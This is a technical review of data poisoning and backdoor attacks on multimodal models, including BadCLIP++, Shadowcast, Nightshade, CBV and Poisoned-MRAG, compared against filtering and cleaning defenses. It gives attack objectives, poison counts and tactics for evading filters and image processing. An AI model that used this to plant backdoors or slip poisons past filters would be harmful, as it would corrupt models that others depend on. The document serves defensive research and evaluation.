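The last two probably failed because the text encoder no longer represented the altered word as "banana". The best method produces clumsy sentences, and methods that produce smoother ones do at least 12 points worse. A person who read the caption would notice a banana that isn't in the photo, and a grammar check might flag the broken sentence. BadCLIP++ pairs are therefore not clean-label, and their disguise works mainly against automatic scores.

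A caption that is mostly about dogs also teaches the model less about bananas. To compensate, BadCLIP++ chooses which captions to alter. Let $\hat T_i$ be the embedding of caption $i$ after the insertion and $\bar T^\star$ the average embedding of the target descriptions. The attacker looks for the set $S$ of $K$ captions whose average is closest to the target:

$$S^*=\arg\min_{|S|=K}\left\lVert\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in S}\hat T_i-\bar T^\star\right\rVert$$

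The method must choose 1,500 captions from 500,000, which is too many combinations to try, so it builds the set greedily, each time adding the caption that brings the set's average nearest to the target. This differs from picking the 1,500 individually closest captions because captions that miss the target in opposite directions cancel out. Greedy selection gave an ASR of 98.92%, compared with 94.52% for the individually closest captions and 91.82% for random captions.

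The distances between the averages explain the gain. BadCLIP's captions, taken from real banana pairs, had an average 0.066 from the target's. Inserting phrases into captions that were not carefully chosen raised the distance to 0.439, and greedy selection of captions lowered it to 0.109. Selection may also make the attack stealthier, because a caption already close to "banana" probably belongs to a photo of fruit or food, where an extra banana is less out of place. But the method selects on text alone, and Liang and colleagues measured how selection affects attack success, not how many pairs a filter removes.

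### Poisoning through text alone

ToxicTextCLIP, Yao and colleagues' attack, leaves every image unchanged. To make a model classify a particular cat photo as a boat, the attacker pairs that photo with many captions about boats. Earlier attackers reused whatever captions they could find, and Yao and colleagues found two weaknesses in this approach.

Captions also describe backgrounds. "A boat on a calm lake" supports the link to boats better than "a boat in a driveway", since driveways are associated with other things. To isolate the background, ToxicTextCLIP tries every way of deleting a few words from each caption and keeps the remainder that best matches the caption's own photo while least resembling the class name. It then ranks the captions by how close that remainder is to the class, so the lake caption would rank higher.

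The other weakness is a shortage of captions. In a collection of a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than the 30 captions an attack needed. ToxicTextCLIP therefore trains a text generator that writes new captions from the embedding of a good caption mixed with some of the embedding of its photo. The attacker keeps the ones whose wording overlaps least.

On Conceptual Captions, these changes raised the success rate against single images from 62.50% to 95.83%. Leaving out either change gave between 83% and 88%. The generated captions were also more fluent than the original web captions, with a perplexity of 409 compared with 755. Perplexity is lower for text that a language model predicts more easily. A filter based on text quality alone would therefore tend to rank the poisons above the originals.

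Fluent captions don't help poisoned pairs pass a consistency filter if they don't match the images, as when a cat photo is captioned as something else. Attacks that put a trigger in the text also use mismatched pairs. For example, they pair boat photos with captions about other things plus a rare word such as "zx", so that any search containing "zx" later returns boats. ToxicTextCLIP's captions are well written, but its pairs are still mismatched.

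### Triggers that are already concepts

The C² attack (short for "concept confusion") adds nothing visible to the picture. Its trigger is a concept that CLIP already represents internally and that appears in ordinary images. If the concept were grass, the attacker would teach the model to connect pictures containing grass to the target class, and would then need only a picture with grass in it at test time.

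This may help the attack against similarity filters, because the score reflects CLIP's associations, including mistaken ones. If an attacker uses a concept that the model already confuses with the target, the filter's encoder is likely to make the same mistake and give the pair a high score. Nobody has isolated this as the cause, but the measurements below are consistent with this explanation.

### How many poisons the filters removed

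Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these filters in their TraceGuard paper (September 2026), running all three on 19 poisoned datasets. The table gives the poison recall in percent for the eight attacks on image-text training. The single-image attack pairs one photo with captions from another class. MM-Poison does the same with a whole class of photos. The Text-Guided Backdoor uses an ordinary word as its trigger and changes the images slightly.

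| Attack | Similarity | VDC | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 100.00 | 32.00 | 0.00 |
| MM-Poison | 99.68 | 99.20 | 0.40 |
| BadCLIP | 97.73 | 94.87 | 13.20 |
| Patch backdoor | 97.40 | 98.40 | 4.80 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.67 | 93.78 | 0.00 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.33 | 89.67 | 6.33 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.11 | 74.65 | 4.00 |
| C² | 1.08 | 18.33 | 4.37 |
| Average over all 19 attacks | 36.54 | 46.90 | 7.41 |
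| Average clean false-positive rate | 4.55 | 23.04 | 3.76 |

These recalls are hard to interpret without the share of clean data lost. The similarity filter discarded about 5% of each dataset, so random deletion would have removed about 5% of the poisons. The filter removed nearly all the mismatched pairs in the first five rows but only 1.08% of C²'s poisons, so C²'s pairs looked more consistent than ordinary ones. Against C², a somewhat stricter cut-off would therefore mostly discard more clean data. BadCLIP++'s recall of 26.33% is five times the chance level, so a stricter cut-off might catch more of its pairs.

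VDC has the highest average recall, but it discards almost a quarter of the clean pairs. On the datasets drawn from Conceptual Captions, it usually discarded 31%, so its 32.00% recall on the single-image attack is no better than chance, even though those captions are plainly wrong. On C² it did worse than chance, removing 18.33% of the poisons and 25.15% of the clean pairs. It did well on BadCLIP++ and the Text-Guided Backdoor, but on the latter it also discarded 65.52% of the clean data.

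High recall didn't always stop the attack either. BadCLIP++ planted about 300 poisoned pairs among 100,000. VDC removed roughly 270 of them, but the ASR fell by only 24 points from around 90%. The remaining 30 or so well-made pairs were evidently enough to keep the backdoor working most of the time.

The filters did worse on attacks against assistants that answer questions about images. Similarity filtering removed 96.55% of the poisons in one of nine such attacks, VL-Trojan, but at most 13.20% in any other. It found none of the poisons from Shadowcast, which pairs altered images with accurate captions, or from MP-Nav, which also links one concept to another. VDC removed 86.21% of the poisons in VL-Trojan and at most 32.40% in any other attack. The similarity filter removed 6.46% of the poisons in CorruptEncoder and 18.20% in PoisonedEncoder, two attacks that poison only images.

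### Results that disagree

The density method did far worse here than in Huang and colleagues' own tests, where it stopped most attacks. The encoder may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues measured distances in a CLIP model that had already trained on the poisoned data, where the backdoor separates triggered images from the rest. A public encoder that has never learned the trigger may place a patched dog image among the other dog images. Li and colleagues tested simple density scores with a frozen public encoder on five attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, scoring each image by the density around it caught between 3% and 7% of the poisons in four of the attacks, which is chance level. It caught 75% on MP-Nav, because that attack takes its poisons from one visual neighborhood. If the density method does need a model trained on the poisoned data, the defender has to train one before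 filtering can begin.

Liang and colleagues got different results from the same filters. In their tests, VDC caught 58.21% of the BadCLIP++ pairs, 31 percentage points less than in Li and colleagues' comparison, with about the same loss of clean data (29.43%). The density method caught 68.38%, compared with 6.33% in Li and colleagues' tests. Liang and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the density method, so its higher recall could come from a much looser cut-off. They also added triggers of several sizes to randomly sampled images rather than scoring a full training set. BadCLIP++ was harder to filter than BadCLIP in both studies, but they don't establish how much of it either filter would remove in practice.

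In a separate experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues found that the CLIP score caught only 2% of successful BadCLIP poisons at a 5% false-positive rate, and that the poisons' scores were almost indistinguishable from those of clean pairs. This 2% is hard to reconcile with the 97.73% in the main comparison. The higher figure is more plausible for BadCLIP as originally designed, because the captions describe a target that isn't in the photo. Training results also support it, since filtering the data cut the attack's success rate by 69.54 points, almost as much as removing every poison would have. The lower figure may come from a different construction of the attack, or from a patch that the scoring encoder already embedded close to the target.

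### Surviving one stage and failing at another

Li and colleagues also trained models under each defense, which makes it possible to compare stages. The table shows how many percentage points each defense took off the attack's success rate, relative to an undefended model trained the same way. RoCLIP, a robust training method, breaks up poisoned pairs by sometimes pairing an image with the most similar caption from a stored pool instead of its own caption.

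| Attack | Similarity filter | CleanCLIP | RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BadCLIP | 69.54 | 10.26 | 0.00 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 46.13 | 0.22 | 92.92 |
| C² | 2.04 | 91.84 | not reported |
| BadCLIP++ | 4.60 | 4.00 | 85.40 |

BadCLIP resists cleaning because its patch already resembles the target, but the patch doesn't disguise the caption, so the filter removes the poisoned pairs. C² passes the filter but hardly survives CleanCLIP, which also raised the model's clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

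C² is probably weak because its trigger occurs in clean data. Trusted pairs don't contain pasted patches, but they do contain everyday concepts such as grass with correct captions, and each of these pairs contradicts the backdoor. Using a common concept would then make the trigger both inconspicuous and easy to unlearn. The C² test was small, though. All its reported changes are multiples of about one percentage point, which suggests roughly a hundred test images. It also used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes come with labels rather than natural captions.

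The results for RoCLIP are less certain because the studies disagree. Li and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated ToxicTextCLIP and BadCLIP++. In the earlier attack papers, however, Yao and colleagues reported that ToxicTextCLIP's single-image attack still succeeded 70.83% of the time after RoCLIP, and Liang and colleagues reported 97.05% for BadCLIP++. In Li and colleagues' tests, RoCLIP also lowered clean performance by 5.20 points with BadCLIP++, 17.80 with ToxicTextCLIP and 58.99 with MM-Poison. All three groups agree that CleanCLIP is weak against the attacks in the table other than C². Yao and colleagues found that ToxicTextCLIP still succeeded 75.00% of the time after CleanCLIP.

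### Combining filters with cleaning

A similarity filter followed by CleanCLIP should stop both attacks, BadCLIP at the filter and C² during cleaning. The published results don't show how well this would work, because Li and colleagues ran each defense separately. In their "VDC + IT" and "CLIPScore + IT" configurations, "IT" stands for ordinary instruction tuning on the filtered data, not a second defense.

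A defender cannot estimate the combined effect of filtering and cleaning by multiplying the attack success rates that remain after each is used alone, because filtering changes the backdoor that cleaning has to remove. With fewer poisons, the model may learn the backdoor less firmly, which would make cleaning more effective than it is on its own. But the pairs that survive a filter are the best disguised, and they may have more effect than an average poisoned pair. Only testing the two defenses together can show which effect is larger.

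The closest existing evidence comes from UBT, a defense that uses image-text similarity to find suspicious pairs, briefly overfits the model to them to strengthen the backdoor, ranks them again, and then makes the model unlearn a smaller selection. Liang and colleagues tested it on 13 attacks. It reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for 12 of them, including BadCLIP, which fell to 0.02%, but BadCLIP++ still had a success rate of 98.67%.

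Every later step of UBT depends on its initial selection of suspicious pairs. If that selection misses the poisons, the model overfits to harmless data and unlearns that instead. Adding steps protects a defender only if the later ones still work after the first has failed. Running CleanCLIP after a similarity filter meets this condition, because CleanCLIP uses separate trusted data and doesn't need to know which pairs were poisoned.

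Even so, that combination is unlikely to work against BadCLIP++, which was designed to survive both stages. In Li and colleagues' comparison, neither the similarity filter nor CleanCLIP reduced its success rate by even five percentage points, although the attacker controlled only the data. The filter left about 220 of the 300 poisons in place, so cleaning would have to remove nearly the same backdoor as before. An attacker could get even more poisons through by scoring the pairs in advance with the public encoder and replacing the ones that fail.

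Designing an attack for both stages lowers its success rate somewhat. In the ablation by Liang and colleagues, mixed captions alone made the backdoor much easier for CleanCLIP to remove, but the better trigger and the choice of captions recovered all but about eight points of the lost attack success rate.

Other combinations may do better. In Li and colleagues' tests, BDetCLIP, which checks inputs when the model is in use, cut the success rate of BadCLIP++ by 83.26 points but cut BadCLIP's by only 29.62. A similarity filter works better against BadCLIP than against BadCLIP++, so the two defenses together would cover both attacks as published. An attacker who knew about both defenses could add BDetCLIP's test to the objective that shapes the trigger while keeping the mixed captions. A fair evaluation of the combined defense would have to include that attack.

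## Clean-label pairs: accurate captions on altered images

A mixed caption such as "a dog a ripe banana on a beach" can pass a similarity filter, but anyone who reads it will notice the banana. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the caption true and altering the picture. A person sees a dog, reads "a dog on a beach" and finds nothing wrong. But the encoder of the model being trained gives the photo an embedding typical of cats, so the model learns to link cat features with the word "dog".

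### Correct by whose standard?

A pair is clean-label if a person would accept its caption as accurate. Defenders can also check pairs automatically, either by having a captioning model describe the image and comparing that description with the caption, or by measuring how close the image's embedding is to the caption's. All three checks usually give the same result on a plainly mismatched pair. A clean-label attack, however, works only if the victim's encoder represents the image as something a person doesn't see in it.

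When a photo is altered so that its embedding matches a different object, a captioning model can name either that object or the one a person sees. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) ran the captioning model BLIP on such photos, and its captions often named what a person would see. The attack had targeted a different image encoder from BLIP's. A captioning model built on the targeted encoder would probably name the wrong object, because it receives only the embedding. A finding that poisons pass a captioning check therefore applies only to the captioning model tested.

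Researchers also disagree about what "clean-label" means. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls its pairs clean-label because image and text match, unlike those in earlier attacks such as the one in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), which ties a group of captions to pictures from the wrong class. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule, under which the attacker takes existing pairs and may change only the image. By that rule Shadowcast is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker writes the texts.

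The stricter rule fits an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and controls the picture but not the caption, while the looser one fits an attacker who uploads new pictures with new descriptions. The stricter rule doesn't guarantee that a person would accept the pair, because an untouched caption can become false if the picture changes enough.

### Hard cases

The mixed captions that Liang and colleagues built for BadCLIP++ fail the definition, however many filters they pass.

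A photo with a visible patch and a true caption meets the clean-label definition. The caption "a cat on a sofa" is still correct if the photo has a checkered square in the corner, although a person might wonder about the square. Guo and colleagues count two older attacks as clean-label while rating their triggers as conspicuous.

Adding a trigger, such as a colored square, to an accurately captioned image makes a weak poison. An attacker who wants the square to mean "banana" has to put it on a photo of a banana to keep the caption true. The model can already match that photo to its caption from the banana alone, so the pair produces little loss and teaches the model little about the square. A clean-label attacker therefore has to alter the picture so that its visible content no longer explains the caption.

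The third case is a matching pair that never enters the training data. Some assistants search a database for the image-text pairs most similar to the user's question and pass them to the model. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) planted five pairs per target question in a database of 481,782. For a question about a photo of the White House, the attacker might want the answer "Buckingham Palace". The attacker writes a description that leads a model to that answer, generates a picture to match it, and alters the picture so that the search ranks the pair near the question. On average, eight assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the attacker's answer to 90% of the questions, compared with 98% when the planted pictures and texts didn't match.

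These pairs pass the caption test, although a moderator might find it strange that each text begins with the user's question. Unlike poisoned training pairs, they never change the model's weights, so deleting the five pairs ends the attack, and fine-tuning the model on clean data would not address it.

### A true caption and a false embedding

Every clean-label pair discussed below has a picture that looks like one concept and encodes like another, with a text that names the visible one. Training links the hidden concept's embedding to the visible concept's name. The result depends on the direction in which the model works. An assistant goes from pictures to text and a generator from text to pictures, so the same kind of pair causes different errors in the two:

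| Attack | Picture looks like | Picture encodes like | Text names | Error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | Joe Biden | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | The assistant calls Trump "Joe Biden" |
| Nightshade | a dog | a cat | a dog | A request for a dog produces a cat |

A change too small to notice can move an embedding this far because it alters every pixel at once. Suppose one feature of an encoder is a weighted sum of the 150,528 color values in a 224×224 image, where each weight is either $+w$ or $-w$. Changing every value by 8/255 of the full range in a random direction shifts the sum by only about $12w$, because most of the changes cancel. If the attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by about $4{,}700w$, nearly 400 times as much. Real encoders are more complicated, but an attacker who has the encoder can search for changes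 that add up in a similar way.

The example also shows why these poisons are fragile. Compression, resizing or a different encoder can break the match between the changes and the weights, and the changes that no longer match mostly cancel out.

### Shadowcast

Xu and colleagues attacked assistants that answer questions about pictures. The attacker picks an original concept to misrepresent, such as Donald Trump, and a destination concept, such as Joe Biden. The attacker can add image-caption pairs to the fine-tuning data but cannot control training.

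To produce each caption, a vision-language model first describes a clean photo of the destination concept, which keeps the text faithful to the picture. A language model then rewrites the description to name the concept clearly. Without this step, a faithful description of a nutritious meal may list the food without mentioning health, and a model would learn little about "healthy" from it.

For the images, let $x_d$ be the clean photo of the destination concept, $x_o$ a photo of the original concept and $F$ the image encoder. The poisoned image $x_p$ solves

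$$\min_{x_p}\lVert F(x_p)-F(x_o)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}$$

The constraint lets each color value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Each image took about 86 seconds on one graphics card.

Xu and colleagues tested four pairs of concepts. Two were label attacks, meant to make the model identify Trump as Biden and a check-engine light as a low-fuel light. The other two were persuasion attacks, meant to make the model describe junk food as healthy and playing video games as good for children's physical health. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean pairs plus between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs, then tested it on 200 new pictures of each original concept.

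With 30 poisoned samples, under 1% of the data, the label attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, they succeeded over 95% of the time for Trump and over 80% for the engine light. Scores on two standard question-answering benchmarks hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attacks.

Persuasion is harder to score, because a response can praise the food without using the word "healthy". Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge each response, and human raters agreed with it 99% of the time on 270 responses per task. The raters also found the poisoned models' answers coherent, though slightly less relevant to the picture in the junk-food task. In the video-game task, a model fine-tuned on clean data alone already described the games as good for physical health for about half the test pictures, so only the rise above that rate is due to the attack.

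Shadowcast also worked when the attacker didn't have the victim's encoder. The team made poisons with InstructBLIP and with MiniGPT-v2, whose image encoders differ from that of the victim, LLaVA-1.5. Attack success was lower overall but still rose with the number of poisons, except in the junk-food task with poisons made on MiniGPT-v2.

Random resizing and cropping during training did not stop any of the four attacks, and JPEG compression of the whole training set stopped one. Attackers can prepare for both by simulating the distortion while they optimize the image. The simulation made the attack stronger against cropping in general and against JPEG in most cases.

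The setup favored the attacker in two ways. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so the model trained on exactly the embeddings the attacker had fitted. The set of 3,500 general descriptions also probably contained few pictures of Trump or engine lights, so hardly any clean pairs would have contradicted the poisons. Xu and colleagues left defenses for later work. One such defense, a similarity filter, missed every Shadowcast poison in Li and colleagues' tests.

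### Nightshade

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion train on hundreds of millions of pairs, but Shan and colleagues pointed out that a generator learns each concept from a small part of that data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a common training set of 600 million pairs, over 92% of the nouns each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000 pairs. To corrupt one concept, poisons only have to outweigh the clean pairs about that concept and closely related ones, which makes poisoning more feasible than the size of the full training set suggested.

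One study first tested plainly mismatched pairs, such as cat photos with captions about dogs. It trained a generator from scratch on a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean pairs related to each attacked concept. According to human raters, adding 500 mismatched pairs corrupted the concept 82% of the time, and adding 1,000 did so 98% of the time. But mismatched pairs are easy to filter.

Nightshade makes each poison count for more and hides the mismatch. Clean photos of dogs vary a great deal, so the updates they produce partly cancel. The attack therefore uses only captions that are strongly about the target concept, and pulls all the images toward pictures that the generator itself produces when asked for the other concept, such as "a photo of a cat". The poisons then all push in nearly the same direction. The attacker starts from a real dog photo $x_t$ that matches its caption and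 looks for a change $\delta$ that brings it close to a generated cat $x^a$:

$$\min_\delta\;\lVert F(x_t+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\max(\lVert\delta\rVert_{LPIPS}-p,\,0)$$

Here $F$ is the generator's image encoder. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how different two pictures look. The second term penalizes any change above the limit $p=0.07$. Shadowcast limits the change to each pixel separately, while Nightshade limits the overall visible difference.

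Across four generators, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisons and more than 84% of the time with 200. An attack counts as successful if a CLIP classifier assigns the picture to the wrong concept, even if that isn't the concept the attacker chose. Clean generators score up to 8% on this measure. With 100 poisons against one concept in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), generation also failed 76% of the time on average for the five most closely related concepts, and 5% of the time for 1,929 distant ones.

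### How few is few

The headline figure of fewer than 100 poisons for SDXL comes from updating an existing generator with 100,000 new pairs. A word as common as "dog", which appears in 0.1% of captions, would occur in about 100 of those pairs, so there were about as many poisons as new clean pairs that used the word correctly.

Models trained from scratch are harder to poison. In the generator trained on a million pairs, Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisons needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of clean pairs for the concept, at a ratio of about 2%. An average concept in that experiment needed about 45 poisons. If the same ratio held for the full LAION-Aesthetic set, a concept with 240,000 clean pairs would need 4,800. That is far more than 100, but still a tiny share of the set's 600 million pairs. Most concepts are rarer and would need fewer.

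The backdoors in Carlini and Terzis's tests were much less sensitive to the amount of clean data, since clean pairs don't contain the trigger. But each additional dog photo with a true caption and an unaltered embedding works against the poison.

The poisoning also faded slowly. After 500 poison samples had corrupted a concept, the team trained the generator on 200,000 more clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

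Shan and colleagues also showed that many attacks at once can ruin a generator for every prompt. When they poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pairs each, SDXL's image quality approached that of random noise. The 25,000 poisoned pairs were mixed with 100,000 clean ones and made up a fifth of the data in the update, so this needs many attackers acting together.

### The filters that Nightshade's creators tried

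The team planted 300 poisons per concept and tested several defenses. The filters in the table each discarded 10% of the clean data. Recaptioning discards nothing but replaces every caption with one from BLIP.

| Defense | Poisons found (%) | Drop in attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing pairs with the highest training loss | 47 | under 5 |
| Removing pairs with low image-caption similarity | 47 | under 4 |
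| Removing outliers by their gradients | under 32 | not reported |
| Recaptioning with BLIP | does not apply | under 6 |

The similarity filter found 89% of the plainly mismatched pairs when it discarded the same share of clean data, so the true captions nearly halved its recall, to 47%. That is still almost five times the 10% that a filter with no signal would have found. Shan and colleagues attribute the filter's weakness to a difference between encoders, since a generator's encoder has to preserve the fine detail needed to rebuild a picture, while a similarity model mainly captures what the picture is about. The 47% recall suggests that some of the perturbation affected the similarity model anyway.

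Even so, the attack barely weakened, because 159 of the 300 poisons remained and 50 are enough for a strong effect. In an update of 100,000 clean pairs, the filter would also discard 10,000 of them to catch 141 poisons.

Counting how often each word appears didn't reveal the attack either. The frequency of almost a fifth of the concepts differed by more than 30% between two random samples of 500,000 pairs from the same clean dataset. Adding 300 poisons changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the attacked concepts, so ordinary variation between samples hid the attack.

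Shan and colleagues assumed that the defender had the tool that makes the poisons, but none of these defenses uses it. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did use it in *LightShed*, running public tools on clean pictures and training a network on the results to estimate the perturbation in a picture. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed flags a picture when the entropy of that estimate, a measure of how much information it holds, exceeds a threshold, and then subtracts the estimate from the picture. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

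That result is much better than any in the table, but it concerns perturbations from published tools. Foerster and colleagues found that a single network can recognize several kinds. A private variant tuned against LightShed would be a harder test.

LightShed describes its detector as an attack because artists use Nightshade's perturbations to deter companies from training on their work without permission, and the detector defeats that protection. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool, almost nine million times by June 2025.

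Removing a perturbation may not require examples of it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses ordinary image-to-image models, chiefly FLUX, to redraw protected pictures without the protection. Unlike LightShed, this method doesn't need paired clean and protected images.

### CBV: poisons made by a diffusion model

Shadowcast and Nightshade need no trigger, but Guo and colleagues built a clean-label backdoor that does. Its targets include newer assistants such as Qwen-2.5-VL. The trigger is a single faint pattern that lowers the CLIP similarity between almost any picture and its caption. When a picture with the trigger shows people, the backdoor is meant to make the assistant talk about dogs instead.

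A clean-label backdoor needs images that match captions about the target but have embeddings like those of triggered images. Earlier clean-label methods add noise until the embeddings match, which leaves visible specks in plain backgrounds. CBV uses a diffusion model to redraw part of the image, and at each step it guides the result toward the embeddings of a triggered image and that image's text. It redraws only the region that matters most for recognizing the content, which it finds with a heat map from another model, and keeps the original caption.

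With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the table gives the range of attack success rates over four assistants, in percent:

| Attack type | Describing pictures | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five older clean-label attacks, made for classifiers | 7 to 15 | 5 to 14 |
| Shadowcast | 56 to 58 | 63 to 66 |
| CBV | 84 to 88 | 84 to 86 |
| Four attacks that change the captions | 88 to 95 | 88 to 94 |

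The older attacks fail badly. Guo and colleagues argue that an assistant has to extract much richer information from an image than a classifier does, and that fitting an embedding to a stand-in model doesn't capture enough of it. The Shadowcast row is less reliable because Shadowcast has no trigger of its own and the comparison used 300 optimization steps for every rival method, while Xu and colleagues used 2,000.

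CBV somewhat degrades the victim model, lowering LLaVA-1.5's question-answering accuracy from 78.2% to 74.9%. It also needs far more poison than Shadowcast's label attacks, reaching 60% success at a 2% poisoning rate and nearly 80% at 4%.

It is not certain that people would accept the captions as accurate, despite the name "clean-label". CBV's pictures differ from the originals by an LPIPS of about 0.24, more than three times Nightshade's limit of 0.07, although the two figures come from different setups. Guo and colleagues argue that a poison needs to look natural rather than stay close to the original, which is reasonable if nobody has the original to compare. But CBV redraws the picture's main subject, which is what the caption describes. Guo and colleagues support their claim of naturalness with sample pictures and similarity scores, not with a test in which people judged the captions.

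The attack withstood four defenses published between 2018 and 2023. One of them, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, detected about 30% of the backdoors. None of the four defenses checks whether the training images match their captions.

### MP-Nav: choosing what to poison

Shadowcast pairs its pictures at random. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *MP-Nav*, argue that the much larger number of clean pairs dilutes randomly chosen poisons. Before the attack begins, their method picks a pair of concepts that are already similar in meaning and the individual samples best able to keep their effect. Adding it to Shadowcast and to an older attack, AtoB, made both more successful while preserving the models' ordinary performance.

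Similar concepts are probably easier because their embeddings start close together, so the perturbation has less distance to cover and the model has less to unlearn. The method therefore suits an attacker who wants a plausible confusion, such as one medicine for another, which is *MP-Nav*'s example. It helps less if the target is fixed in advance and has no close neighbor. The selection can also expose the attack, as when the density score detected it in Li and colleagues' tests.

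### What the perturbation has to survive

Every attack here except the plain patch depends on a perturbation that the attacker fits to a surrogate, an encoder they have and hope resembles the victim's. Nightshade has the best measurements of how much less often an attack succeeds when the two models differ. The table gives its attack success rates in percent with 200 poisons. Rows show the model on which the attacker built the poisons, and columns show the model trained on them.

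| Attacker's model | Trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 96 | 76 | 72 | 79 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87 | 87 | 78 | 86 |
| SDXL | 90 | 85 | 91 | 90 |
| DeepFloyd | 87 | 81 | 80 | 90 |

Even the worst combination reached 72%, so a defender gains little just by using a different generator. The choice of surrogate still matters a lot. Poisons built on SDXL, the strongest model, lost almost nothing when they moved to another model, while those built on the small model trained from scratch lost about 20 points. Shan and colleagues think that better models extract more general features, which would give attackers an advantage as public models improve. CBV's results are consistent with this, since its success rates on four assistants differed by only a few points even though it fitted every poison to CLIP.

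Processing the images weakens clean-label poisons more than mismatched ones, because a mismatched pair doesn't rely on fine pixel detail. When Liu and colleagues compared the two in their search database, purification, which tries to clean perturbations out of the images, worked well against the clean-label pairs but had limited effect on the mismatched ones, whose picture was the user's own. Unlike the mismatched pairs, the clean-label pairs also needed full access to the search model and a perturbation of up to 32/255, four times Shadowcast's limit.

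A defender can exploit this weakness by compressing, resizing or redrawing every image before training. The attacker can respond by simulating the same processing while optimizing the poison, as Xu and colleagues did for cropping and JPEG compression. Simulating a redrawing model such as FLUX would take much more compute, since the attacker would have to optimize through the whole generator for each image. The defender could also switch to another generator afterward.

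## Whether an effective poison must leave a detectable trace

Attackers can usually get past defenses, for example by simulating a defender's image processing, because most defenses look for something that a poison can lose and still work. Tan and Shokri hid a backdoor's internal signature while keeping its effect, and Qi and colleagues did so by changing only the data. To avoid this weakness, Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard by asking which properties a set of poisons must keep to work.

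The argument for a detectable trace is that the poisons have to act together. If an attacker plants 300 pairs among 100,000, those few pairs can change what the model learns only if they push it in the same direction, and for that they need something in common. Each pair may look faultless on its own, but the relations between pairs should expose the group. If so, a filter that examines those relations would catch any poison that works.

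The steps of this argument have very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A successful attack raises the target behavior by some minimum amount | Definition |
| At least one group of poisons that share a pattern contributes to the rise | Derived, assuming that everything the estimate leaves out is small |
| The group contributes more if its members' training updates point the same way | Derived for a single linear layer |
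| The group stands out in relations between a public encoder's embeddings | Tested only |
| A filter on those relations catches every poison that works | No proof, and several of the stress tests contradict it |

### From a working attack to a shared pattern

Let $J$ measure how strongly a trained model shows the attacker's target behavior, and let $\Delta J$ be the rise in $J$ that the poisons cause. The attack succeeds if $\Delta J\ge\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest rise that the attacker needs. Li and colleagues split the rise into parts:

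$$\Delta J=R+\epsilon\sum_{z\in\mathcal Z}I(z)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data. Each $z$ is a pattern that several poisons share, such as a trigger, a phrase or a link between two concepts, and $I(z)$ is the influence of the poisons that carry it, estimated by adding up their separate effects. The remainder $R$ holds everything the estimate leaves out, including interactions between examples. If $|R|<\kappa$, the remainder alone can't make the attack succeed, so at least one pattern must satisfy

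$$\max_{z\in\mathcal Z}I(z)\ge\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal Z|}$$

where $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of patterns. The algebra is correct, but the condition on $R$ is an assumption that nobody has measured. There is some reason to doubt it. The jump that Souly and colleagues saw between 100 and 250 poisoned documents looks more like a threshold than a sum of separate effects. (A threshold in attack success can sit on top of a smooth change in $J$, so this is only a hint.)

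The bound also gets weaker as the number of patterns grows. Suppose $\kappa=0.5$, $|R|=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.003$. If all the poisons share one pattern, its influence must be at least 133, but if the attacker spreads them over 100 patterns, the largest influence need only reach 1.3. A pattern must still exist, but it may be too weak to detect.

The next step concerns what gives a pattern influence. For a linear layer inside the model, the gradient that example $i$ produces is the product of $h_i$, the representation that enters the layer, and $\delta_i$, the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The agreement between two examples' gradients then splits in the same way:

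$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

Two examples push the weights in the same direction when they have similar representations and pull the output the same way. This alignment matters a great deal for a small group of poisons. If 300 poisons each produce a gradient of length one, the average gradient has length one when they all line up, but only $1/\sqrt{300}$, about 0.06, when they are at right angles to each other.

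All this assumes that the poisons are a small minority. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filtering fails when poisons make up more of the data. They told a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained other models on the rest. Those models acquired the preference anyway, and none of 11 data-level defenses reliably prevented it, not even having another model paraphrase every answer. A classifier trained on labeled samples of the poisons sorted data into five kinds with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

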